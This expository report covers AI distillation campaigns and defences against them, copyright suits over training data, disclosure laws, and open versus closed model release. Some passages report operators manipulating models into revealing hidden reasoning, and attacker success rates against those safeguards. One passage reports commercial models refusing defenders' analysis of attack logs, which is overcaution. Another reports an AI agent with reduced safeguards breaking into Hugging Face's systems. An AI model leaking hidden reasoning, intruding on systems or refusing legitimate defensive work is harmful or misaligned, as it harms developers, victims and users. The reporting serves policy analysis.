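The loss is zero if the student was certain of every token, and it grows as the teacher's choices become more surprising to the student. Suppose the student gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. With natural logarithms the loss is 1.00, and the last token accounts for three quarters of it. If training raises the last probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.43. The student therefore learns most from tokens it would not have written itself. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) show in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that these surprising tokens also cause the largest adjustments to the student's weights.

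Training a student model on answers alone teaches it little about solving hard problems. If the answer to a competition problem is 204, training on it makes the student more likely to write 204 after that problem, but helps little with other problems. A reasoning trace can be thousands of tokens long and break the solution into steps small enough for the student to learn. According to Ding and colleagues, tens of thousands of traces can be enough to give a student reasoning ability comparable to the teacher's.

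A distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student then practises on its own answers instead of copying the teacher's. The benefits of distillation vary. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Interconnects, a newsletter whose author builds open models, says that distillation can bring massive gains in an area where a developer has no full training process of its own. It adds that most distillation is more routine, with developers using a model to clean up and refine data they already have.

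### Why developers hide the reasoning

Since releasing o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning traces and shown users a summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the reasoning for safety.

The safety reason for hiding traces has merit. A trace helps a monitor only if training hasn't taught the model to make it look good, and without such training, a trace may contain things a company wouldn't want customers to see. Hiding traces removes the pressure to clean them up. But the safety reason would still allow OpenAI to show raw traces to researchers who knew what to expect, whereas the wish to stop copying is a reason to show them to as few people as possible.

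Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic also has its models summarise their reasoning to make it less useful for training. This also makes the reasoning less useful to customers, because a full trace helps them follow a solution and find the mistake in it. Ding and colleagues found matches in the summaries for only 18% of the passages they searched for from the original traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries can also introduce false statements and leave out important logical steps.

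### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access in China and says the developers went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

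The campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual on its own. Anthropic says they stood out because many accounts sent similar requests aimed at the same few skills. The campaigns were also cheap compared with original research. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would have cost $480,000, not counting what the distillers spent on their own models and training.

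Google and OpenAI complained in the same month about attempts to copy their models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that, according to Google, aimed to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning ability in languages other than English. OpenAI told Congress that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces and were combining artificial data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences.

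In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a more specific case, in which operators manipulated its models into revealing reasoning that should have stayed hidden, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25 with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI had stopped it by July 28. It did not say how many requests succeeded.

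OpenAI linked a core group of the operators to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and raises the possibility that OpenAI's models helped to train it. The campaign peaked more than a week after the release, so nothing obtained during the peak could have gone into it.

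Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. The Chinese government has rejected the American allegations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers. In October, Anthropic said that Z.ai had also tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

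The accusers hold nearly all the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own platforms, but outsiders cannot examine most of this. Researchers in Germany and elsewhere, whose work The Indian Express described in August, ran one outside test. They had found a way to recover hidden reasoning from proprietary models, and they gave open-weight models the opening words of such reasoning to see how the models would continue. For some prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers said the result could not establish that distillation was the cause.

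Even if every allegation is true, copying may explain only part of the Chinese developers' progress. GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the leading public American models despite its small size, and according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation is Z.ai's skill. The company has been developing this line of models since 2021. But a skilled team can also make the best use of distilled data, so skill and copying could both have contributed.

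Distillation is common among American developers too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that a court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Learning from open weights breaks no access rules if the licence allows it, so the Nvidia case is quite different from using thousands of false accounts. The xAI case is closer to what the Chinese companies are accused of. Critics such as Computer Weekly also accuse the complaining companies of a double standard, because those companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission.

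### What the defences achieve

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers that could adapt to the defences tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier exchange. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If these rates held for every attempt and each success yielded one trace, collecting 50,000 traces would take about 93,000 attempts against the first model and 25 million against the second. Making 25 million attempts would involve more exchanges than Anthropic's February allegations did in total, and would give OpenAI many chances to notice and ban the accounts. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test covered the recovery of hidden reasoning, not distillation from ordinary answers.

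Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from actual traffic that new methods have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by around 90 to 99%. The estimate leaves out attempts that went undetected and copying through other providers. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and punishes persistent offenders with bans and usage limits.

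These defences reduce revenue and can inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the $15 per million assumed above, each trillion would be worth $15 million, a small amount beside the company's revenue. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean hundreds in every million. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* observes that an innocent customer might find this policy hard to accept. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against easy access to their products. Anthropic has accepted a good deal of inconvenience for a defence against copying that it says is roughly as robust as the one that keeps Claude from helping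 to build biological weapons.

Ding and colleagues looked for a defence that would let users keep the reasoning traces. In their method, PART, a small model rewrites each trace before the user sees it. It removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which are of little use to a reader but have a large effect on the student model's training because the student predicts them poorly. It also moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the steps that lead to them. People can follow this order easily, as mathematicians often state a result before proving it, but a student that learns it has to generate each conclusion before working through the steps. The rewriting adds about 4% to the computation.

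On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17% after training on the original traces and 46.88% after training on the rewritten ones. A student model with 14 billion parameters fell from 43.75% to 25.83%. In a small survey, most participants judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. Collecting more data did not make up for the rewriting, because student models trained on many rewritten traces still did worse than those trained on fewer originals. Using a larger student model might, since the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher after training on rewritten traces than the smaller one did after training on originals.

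In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) intervene earlier. As the teacher generates text, they shift the probabilities of its next tokens towards choices that would make a student worse. In a talk with the same title, co-author Zico Kolter reported that this cut a student's accuracy from 62% to about 45% while the teacher's stayed at 80%. Stray computer code appeared in the traces, in the middle of problems about schoolchildren's money, and Kolter expected that distillers could write filters to get around the method. Hartman and colleagues similarly object that a distiller who can tell which traces are damaged can discard them or ask again.

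PART may be vulnerable too. Words typical of self-talk make up 2.9% of the original traces and 0.4% of the rewritten ones, and a simple program can detect the difference. Ding and colleagues see this as an advantage because it could help identify models that learned from rewritten traces. But a distiller could also use it to recognise text that needs repair. *The Distillation Game* reports that student models that adapt to leading defences recover substantially more ability than the usual tests suggest, and concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

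OpenAI's Brockman has called distillation ultimately a technical question. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), he sees chips and data centres as the company's lasting protection against competitors. A rival with a good copy of a model still needs hardware to serve it to customers. If he is right, OpenAI has less to lose from copying than its complaints to Congress suggest.

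### Whether secrecy makes models safer

Developers argue that protecting their models also protects the public. A student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards, because the filters and monitoring stay on the teacher's servers and the student's developers decide which requests it is trained to refuse. OpenAI adds that harmless outputs can pass on dangerous skills. For example, a student trained on many examples of defensive security work may become better at attacks, even if the teacher would have refused to help with one. Hartman and colleagues, who do not sell a model, also say that distilled models often lose their teacher's safety training.

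Kimi K3 is an example of what the developers have in mind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. But the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public versions have those safeguards, so a criminal may get more help from Kimi K3.

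Moonshot could have added such safeguards to Kimi K3, and a developer that learned nothing from American models could also leave them out, so distillation does not explain their absence. Distillation matters because it may bring dangerous abilities sooner to developers who take few precautions, though how much sooner is disputed. According to a White House memorandum, distilled copies do not reach the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), who quotes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1. The British institute has put the lag of open models at four to seven months. With a lag this short, better protection would probably delay dangerous copies without preventing them. A few extra months are still useful if software companies spend them repairing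 the flaws that the strongest models have found.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects the premise that distillation is harmful. In Meta's August 10, 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He argues that open-source AI depends on models learning from other models and that the United States will not lead if it restricts its own developers. He thinks falling behind would endanger national security more than any particular problem in AI's development. His view of safety also differs from that of the companies trying to stop distillation. He wants many people to have capable systems that check one another, and considers it most dangerous for leading developers to keep powerful models to themselves.

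Fortune (2026) reports that critics found Zuckerberg's essay self-serving. Meta plans to release open models again and would benefit from freedom to learn from its rivals, though Anthropic and OpenAI have at least as much to gain from the opposite rule. A more serious difficulty is that Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign developers, while Anthropic argues that distillation undermines those controls by letting foreign developers acquire abilities that they would otherwise need more chips to develop. Zuckerberg could reply that American developers gain more from open learning than foreign ones do, but the essay does not show this. His principle also covers less than it seems to, because it gives nobody a right to see the reasoning traces that a developer hides.

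The safety argument for secrecy is weakest for hidden reasoning traces. The developer can still check its own models' traces for signs of deception, but independent researchers have to rely on summaries or on what the developer reports, and they cannot tell whether a summary left out something important. The developer has little commercial reason to give them access, because their findings may embarrass it and anyone with access could leak the traces.

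Defences that alter traces can cause the same problem less obviously. Hartman and colleagues delete the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, starting with those that set out a plan, express doubt or check earlier steps. These sentences teach a student model the most, and a reader can usually follow the solution without them. But a researcher looking for deception would want to read the sentences where the model made a plan or changed its approach. PART preserves more of the content but also removes signs of hesitation and reorders the steps, so the reader can no longer see how the model reached its answer.

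The test of Kimi K3 depended on hidden traces that the researchers had recovered through a security flaw. They reported the flaw, which could also have exposed users' passwords, and the companies closed it. That was right, but other researchers can no longer use the flaw to repeat the comparison and check the claim that Kimi K3 copied American models. Developers could let vetted researchers read raw traces under supervision, much as they already offer their most sensitive models only to selected users. This would reveal far less to competitors than showing the traces to every customer.

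## How copyright claims shape training data and disclosure

Critics point out that developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Dozens of lawsuits are now under way over whether it was legal to copy the works for this purpose. The outcomes affect which data developers use, what they pay for it and how much they reveal about it.

### Acquiring, training and reproducing

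In the United States, developers mostly rely on fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the owner's market. The defendant has a stronger case if the use is transformative, which roughly means it serves a different purpose from the original. Courts have looked separately at how a developer acquired the works and how it trained on them. Owners can also sue over answers that reproduce a work, and a developer can win on one of these three issues but lose on another.

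In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that authors filed in 2024, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and that Anthropic could also buy print books and scan them. But Anthropic had saved more than 7 million pirated books in a central library, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, and Alsup found that this violated the authors' rights. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on damages. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. That judge overruled objectors who wanted Anthropic to delete its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Piracy Settlement Gets Final Approval*. The settlement covers only past copying of listed books, so owners of other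 works can still sue, and so can anyone whose book Claude reproduces in an answer.

Meta also won on training in June 2025, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but its victory depended on the plaintiffs' weak evidence. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), from a website that follows these cases for authors, explains that Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use of 13 authors' books highly transformative. The plaintiffs therefore had to win decisively on market harm, and the record contained no evidence of it. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) adds that Chhabria warned of "market dilution", in which AI-written works compete with the originals, and thought it could defeat fair use in a better-prepared case.

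*Kadrey* continues over Meta's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download pirated books. BitTorrent users automatically upload pieces of a file to one another while they download it, so Meta may have distributed the books as well as copied them. Meta replies that the uploading was part of a download with a lawful purpose (TorrentFreak, *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues*). PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that the order, dated October 19, 2026, also requires Meta to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that no longer exist.

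Ross Intelligence, the developer, lost *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the first federal appeal over AI training. Ross had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, and trained it on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, editors' short summaries of points of law. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Ross used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw did, and it could have trained on the court opinions, which are free. But the tool only returned existing passages, and the court left open whether the same reasoning applies to models that write new text. On December 2, the court refused to rehear the case, according to Moreno (2026), in *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*. A trial court must still decide the damages.

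Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that the court in *Ross* counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost licence fees of this kind. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, each licence a developer buys will help prove that such a market exists, and so weaken the developer's fair use defence for the works it did not license.

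In November 2025, a German court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's model weights contained copies of song lyrics, even though weights are only numbers. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that ChatGPT could reproduce large parts of the lyrics almost word for word when simply asked for them. European Union law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception did not cover lasting copies inside a model. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court also held OpenAI responsible for the infringing answers, not the users who asked for them.

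OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026) reports its argument that models learn statistical relationships from huge datasets and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve. This may be true of most training text, but a model can still memorise a few famous songs. In a 2026 ruling against the music generator Suno, the Munich regional court compared such a model to an MP3 file, which loses some detail but is still a copy. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that a British court had ruled the opposite way in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. If the German view prevails, a developer that publishes its model's weights may also be distributing the songs.

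### What a pirated book cost Anthropic

The *Bartz* settlement covers about 482,000 works, which comes to $3,112 each. The judge awarded the authors' lawyers about $101 million, which leaves roughly $2,900 per work before authors and publishers divide it. US law sets a usual minimum of $750 in damages for each work and a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For 482,000 works, that is between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

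Lawful copies would have cost much less than the settlement. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, Anthropic could have done so for all 482,000 books for under $10 million. The ruling and the settlement therefore give developers a strong reason to acquire books legally, but buying used copies does little for authors, who earn nothing from those sales.

Costs like these burden small developers most. At Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026, $1.5 billion is about 17 days of revenue, but it would be 150 years of revenue for a developer that earns $10 million a year. The amount depends on how many works a developer copied, so, like the cost of training, it is easier to bear for a developer with many customers. Legal fees can do similar damage before a court rules. Ross closed years before it lost its appeal, and said the lawsuit had stopped it from raising money.

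### Changes to data and products

A developer can avoid much of this risk by licensing data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual study of what developers disclose, notes that developers have bought data from news publishers and online platforms under mostly secret contracts. Outsiders rarely learn the total price or what individual writers receive. Licensing favours developers with money. It also favours large copyright owners, because one deal with a publisher is easier to negotiate than thousands with individual authors. Being able to pay may not be enough, since an owner can refuse, as Thomson Reuters did when Ross sought a licence for Westlaw's content.

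Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written. No outside author can claim to have written it, but the model usually learned from copyrighted works and may repeat parts of them. Synthetic data has also spread for reasons besides lawsuits. Wan and colleagues report that developers have nearly exhausted publicly available text and that synthetic data has become more promising as models have improved.

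Developers can make a model less likely to repeat protected text by removing duplicate documents before training, because models tend to memorise passages that appear many times. They can also check answers before users see them. A simple filter divides each protected text into overlapping runs of, say, 30 words and stores a fingerprint of each run, which is a number computed from its words. As the model writes, the filter computes the fingerprint of the latest 30 words and blocks the answer if it finds a match. This takes little computation, but a model that changes one word in every 30 will get past it. The filter also leaves any copy in the weights untouched, so it would not fully answer the Munich court's objection, and it makes memorised text harder for plaintiffs and researchers to find.

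Business customers worry that copyright owners will sue them over a model's answers. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to cover the legal costs of commercial customers who kept its filters switched on, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within months. These promises shift the cost to companies that can do something to prevent copying. They also give large developers another advantage, because a promise to pay is worth little if the company might not have the money.

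### Why researchers want to know what is in the data

A list of training data shows copyright owners what a developer copied. Safety researchers need similar information, partly to detect contamination, which occurs when test questions also appear in the training data. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests that are new to it and all of those it met in training. If half the requests in a safety test had leaked into the training data, the model would refuse 95% of them, and its failure rate would look half as high as it is on new requests. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

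Researchers also search training data for dangerous or illegal content. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a widely used dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, and that they found them only because they could look inside the dataset. Disclosure can also help reveal bias. A medical model trained mostly on records from one population may do badly with others, and a hospital could anticipate this if it knew where the records came from.

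Even developers that publish their models' weights rarely describe their training data fully. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### What disclosure laws require

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must address, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. A developer that reports copyrighted material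 and no licences gives potential plaintiffs a reason to investigate.

However, the summary only has to be "high-level". An illustrator might learn a dataset's source and collection dates, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A researcher checking whether a particular test question had leaked into the training data would have the same difficulty. Enforcement is also uncertain, because the attorney general has to act under California's general unfair competition law (Mondaq, *When Courts Become The Regulator*).

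Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that its datasets were trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as saying they are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to a news report on SoylentNews, xAI gave the example that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too. This danger is plausible for a detailed list, but much less so for a summary that names only broad kinds of source. In March 2026, a judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle but found xAI's claims too general to justify suspending the law. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28.

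The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. In its July 2025 template, the European Commission asks them to name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains. The template also covers user data, synthetic data and the removal of illegal content. Researchers can learn more about bias from a list of domains than from California's broad categories, but they still cannot determine from it whether a given document was in the data. Trade secrecy limits the EU summary as well, and the Commission asks for much less detail about privately licensed data than about scraped websites. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

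### Whether lawsuits cause secrecy

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7. Companies scored worst on the resources used to build their models, such as data and computing power, where they averaged 9.2 points out of 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3 of those points, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none.

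The fall in the average overstates any change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the questions and left only 9 unchanged, and many of the revised questions are stricter. Also, the number of companies that submitted their own reports fell from 14 to 7. Still, some companies withdrew information they had previously published.

Copyright lawsuits against AI companies multiplied over the same years, and Meta's history shows how disclosure can lead to one. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model named its data sources, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* relied on that paper when they sued in July. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that named no datasets. That is too soon for this lawsuit to explain why Meta stopped naming its datasets, but Meta may have feared being sued, since other copyright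 owners had already sued AI companies.

Competition could explain much of the secrecy, even without the threat of lawsuits. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, three months before authors first sued it over ChatGPT. It cited competition and safety, though a company worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to say so publicly. xAI's case against California also rests partly on concerns about competitors. Companies are secretive about computing power too, which gives copyright owners no grounds to sue. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

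If lawsuits were the main cause of growing secrecy, companies should have become more secretive about data than about computing power, and those facing the most suits should have changed the most. The index is a poor test of this because few of its questions stayed the same. IBM scored 95, so the threat of lawsuits does not make disclosure impossible. IBM and the two next-highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may demand to know what they are buying. The three sellers may also have had less to hide.

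Lawsuits have also exposed information that companies had kept private. *Bartz* revealed the size of Anthropic's pirate library, and the October order in *Kadrey* requires Meta to identify the people behind its downloads. But lawyers ask for proof of copying, not evidence of contamination or dangerous content. The answers also tend to arrive years after the model's release.

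## Open weights, paid access or restricted access

A developer can publish a trained model's weights, sell access through an API, or limit access to users it selects. The choice affects what the developer earns and whether it can correct a mistake after release.

| | Open weights | Paid access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer earns | Nothing from copies that others run, but perhaps more from its other products | A fee for every token | Fees from a small group, sometimes offset by free credits |
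| What it can control | Licence terms, and refusals that users can train away | Filters, monitoring, prices and bans | The same, and who gets in |
| Whether it can undo the release | No | Yes, by switching the model off | Yes, with fewer users to cut off |

### Why a company gives weights away

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its power to charge for the model. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to develop and costs $2 per million tokens to run. The developer would like to charge $10 per million tokens. A hosting company that downloads the weights has no development costs to recover and can charge $2.50, if the licence allows it. Publishing therefore suits companies that earn their money elsewhere, or that could not have charged $10 anyway.

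Some companies sell a complement of AI models, meaning a product people want more of when models are cheap. Cloud computing is one example. A social network is another, since it can use models to select posts and help advertisers. If such a network spends $3 billion a year running models, publishes their weights, and outside engineers then find ways to cut that bill by 10%, it saves $300 million a year even if it never sells access to the models.

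*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes Meta's case for its open Llama models as commercial as much as safety-driven. Meta told businesses that they could adapt Llama, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. It put the cost of running Llama 3.1 405B at roughly half that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta also acknowledged that it would benefit from wide adoption. Developers who build their software around Llama produce tools that Meta can use, and they have a reason to stay with the next version. When Zuckerberg published his defence of open models in August 2026, Meta was planning to release such models again.

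Open weights also put pressure on the prices leading developers can charge. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated what a 100-million-token hacking exercise would cost at advertised prices. Commey gives the figures as about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures don't account for whether each model succeeds at the exercise. But where a cheaper model is good enough, the leader has to cut its price or offer something much better. A company behind the frontier gives up little by publishing its weights, because few customers would have paid it the leader's price.

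The leading Chinese developers are in that position, and combine publishing weights with selling access. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and resell it. Moonshot began selling hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised chips), which would cost about $1.7 million a year at $3 an hour per chip. Most customers will therefore still pay somebody to host it, and Moonshot is an obvious choice. Open weights may also attract foreign companies that would not send their data to a server in China. The Chinese government encourages open releases, and called for cross-border open-source communities in its 2025 plan for global AI governance.

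### Why companies that live on API revenue keep weights closed

Anthropic funds its research from its high margin on each sale, and it would lose that margin if every cloud company could host Claude. Commey says controlled access also protects the developer's usage data, its customers' dependence on it, and its power over the products that others build on the model. The developer gets these benefits whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer.

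Such a company can still publish a model that barely competes with its best one. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, whose larger version runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Before the release, OpenAI tested what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model, because it would be unable to intervene afterwards.

An API lets the developer give different users different answers. An engineer who has to repair a flaw in a bank's software and a thief who wants to exploit it may ask about it in identical words. A model given only the text has to refuse some engineers or help some thieves. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that developers give such answers only to users whose identity and purpose they have verified. People who run open weights on their own machines don't go through this check.

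The developer can also withdraw a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of its newest model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both versions for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable came back on July 1. No order could have recalled DeepSeek-R1, because people had been copying it for more than a year. But a business that had built its work around Fable lost it for almost three weeks, a risk it would not have faced running downloaded weights.

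### Whom secrecy delays

The main safety argument against open weights is that a developer cannot undo their release, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that open models support research and widen access to powerful tools, but notes that nobody can contain them once they are released and that others can retrain them to bypass their safeguards.

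Supporters of openness reply that defenders need these models too. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the attacker, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. They then used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. The case shows that safety filters can obstruct defenders, but it is not evidence that open weights or ordinary paid access leads to such attacks, because the intruder was mainly an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards.

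Commey treats the dispute as a question of who can find a substitute for a withheld model. A state agency or a large criminal group may steal the model, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign equivalent. A small hospital may have none of these options. In the mathematical model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate λ per year. The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is therefore e^(−λ*t*). Immediate publication would raise the group's chance of having the capability by then by the same amount.

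With the illustrative values λ = 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and λ = 0.70 for defenders, the attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and the defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the weights therefore helps the defenders more than it helps these attackers. But amateurs with no other route to access gain the most, because publication raises their chance of access from about zero to 100%. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on how much damage these amateurs do, how much protection the defenders build, and how much it matters that nobody can recall the weights.

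Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards come out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because they stop many casual users. These percentages are not probabilities, and none of the assumed values comes from measurement. When Commey allows a wider range of assumptions, permanent control comes out best 32.3% of the time, almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

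Each company's safety argument also tends to suit its business, as Zuckerberg's case for openness suits Meta's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the US government to be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails safety tests. This would favour developers that sell access, because a release can't be reversed once the weights are published. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that safety rules already favour closed developers because they keep custody of their models.

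Commey shows that private incentives can lead a company to restrict access to a model too much or too little. A company that profits from exclusivity may restrict access more than is good for society, because it ignores the protections that defenders could have built with the model. A company that wants to undercut a rival or set a technical standard may release too much, because the harm from misuse falls on outsiders. The case for withholding a model seems strongest when it has dangerous abilities that no other available model has. Once several open models have the same abilities, withholding another mostly inconveniences honest users.

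### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic believed that its model Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Kutler and Weldon (2026) report that these included Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

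This is staged access, in which selected users get a model first and wider groups follow. OpenAI used a version of it in 2019, publishing the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model. That delay gave people time to study possible misuse. Glasswing had the more concrete purpose of letting defenders repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

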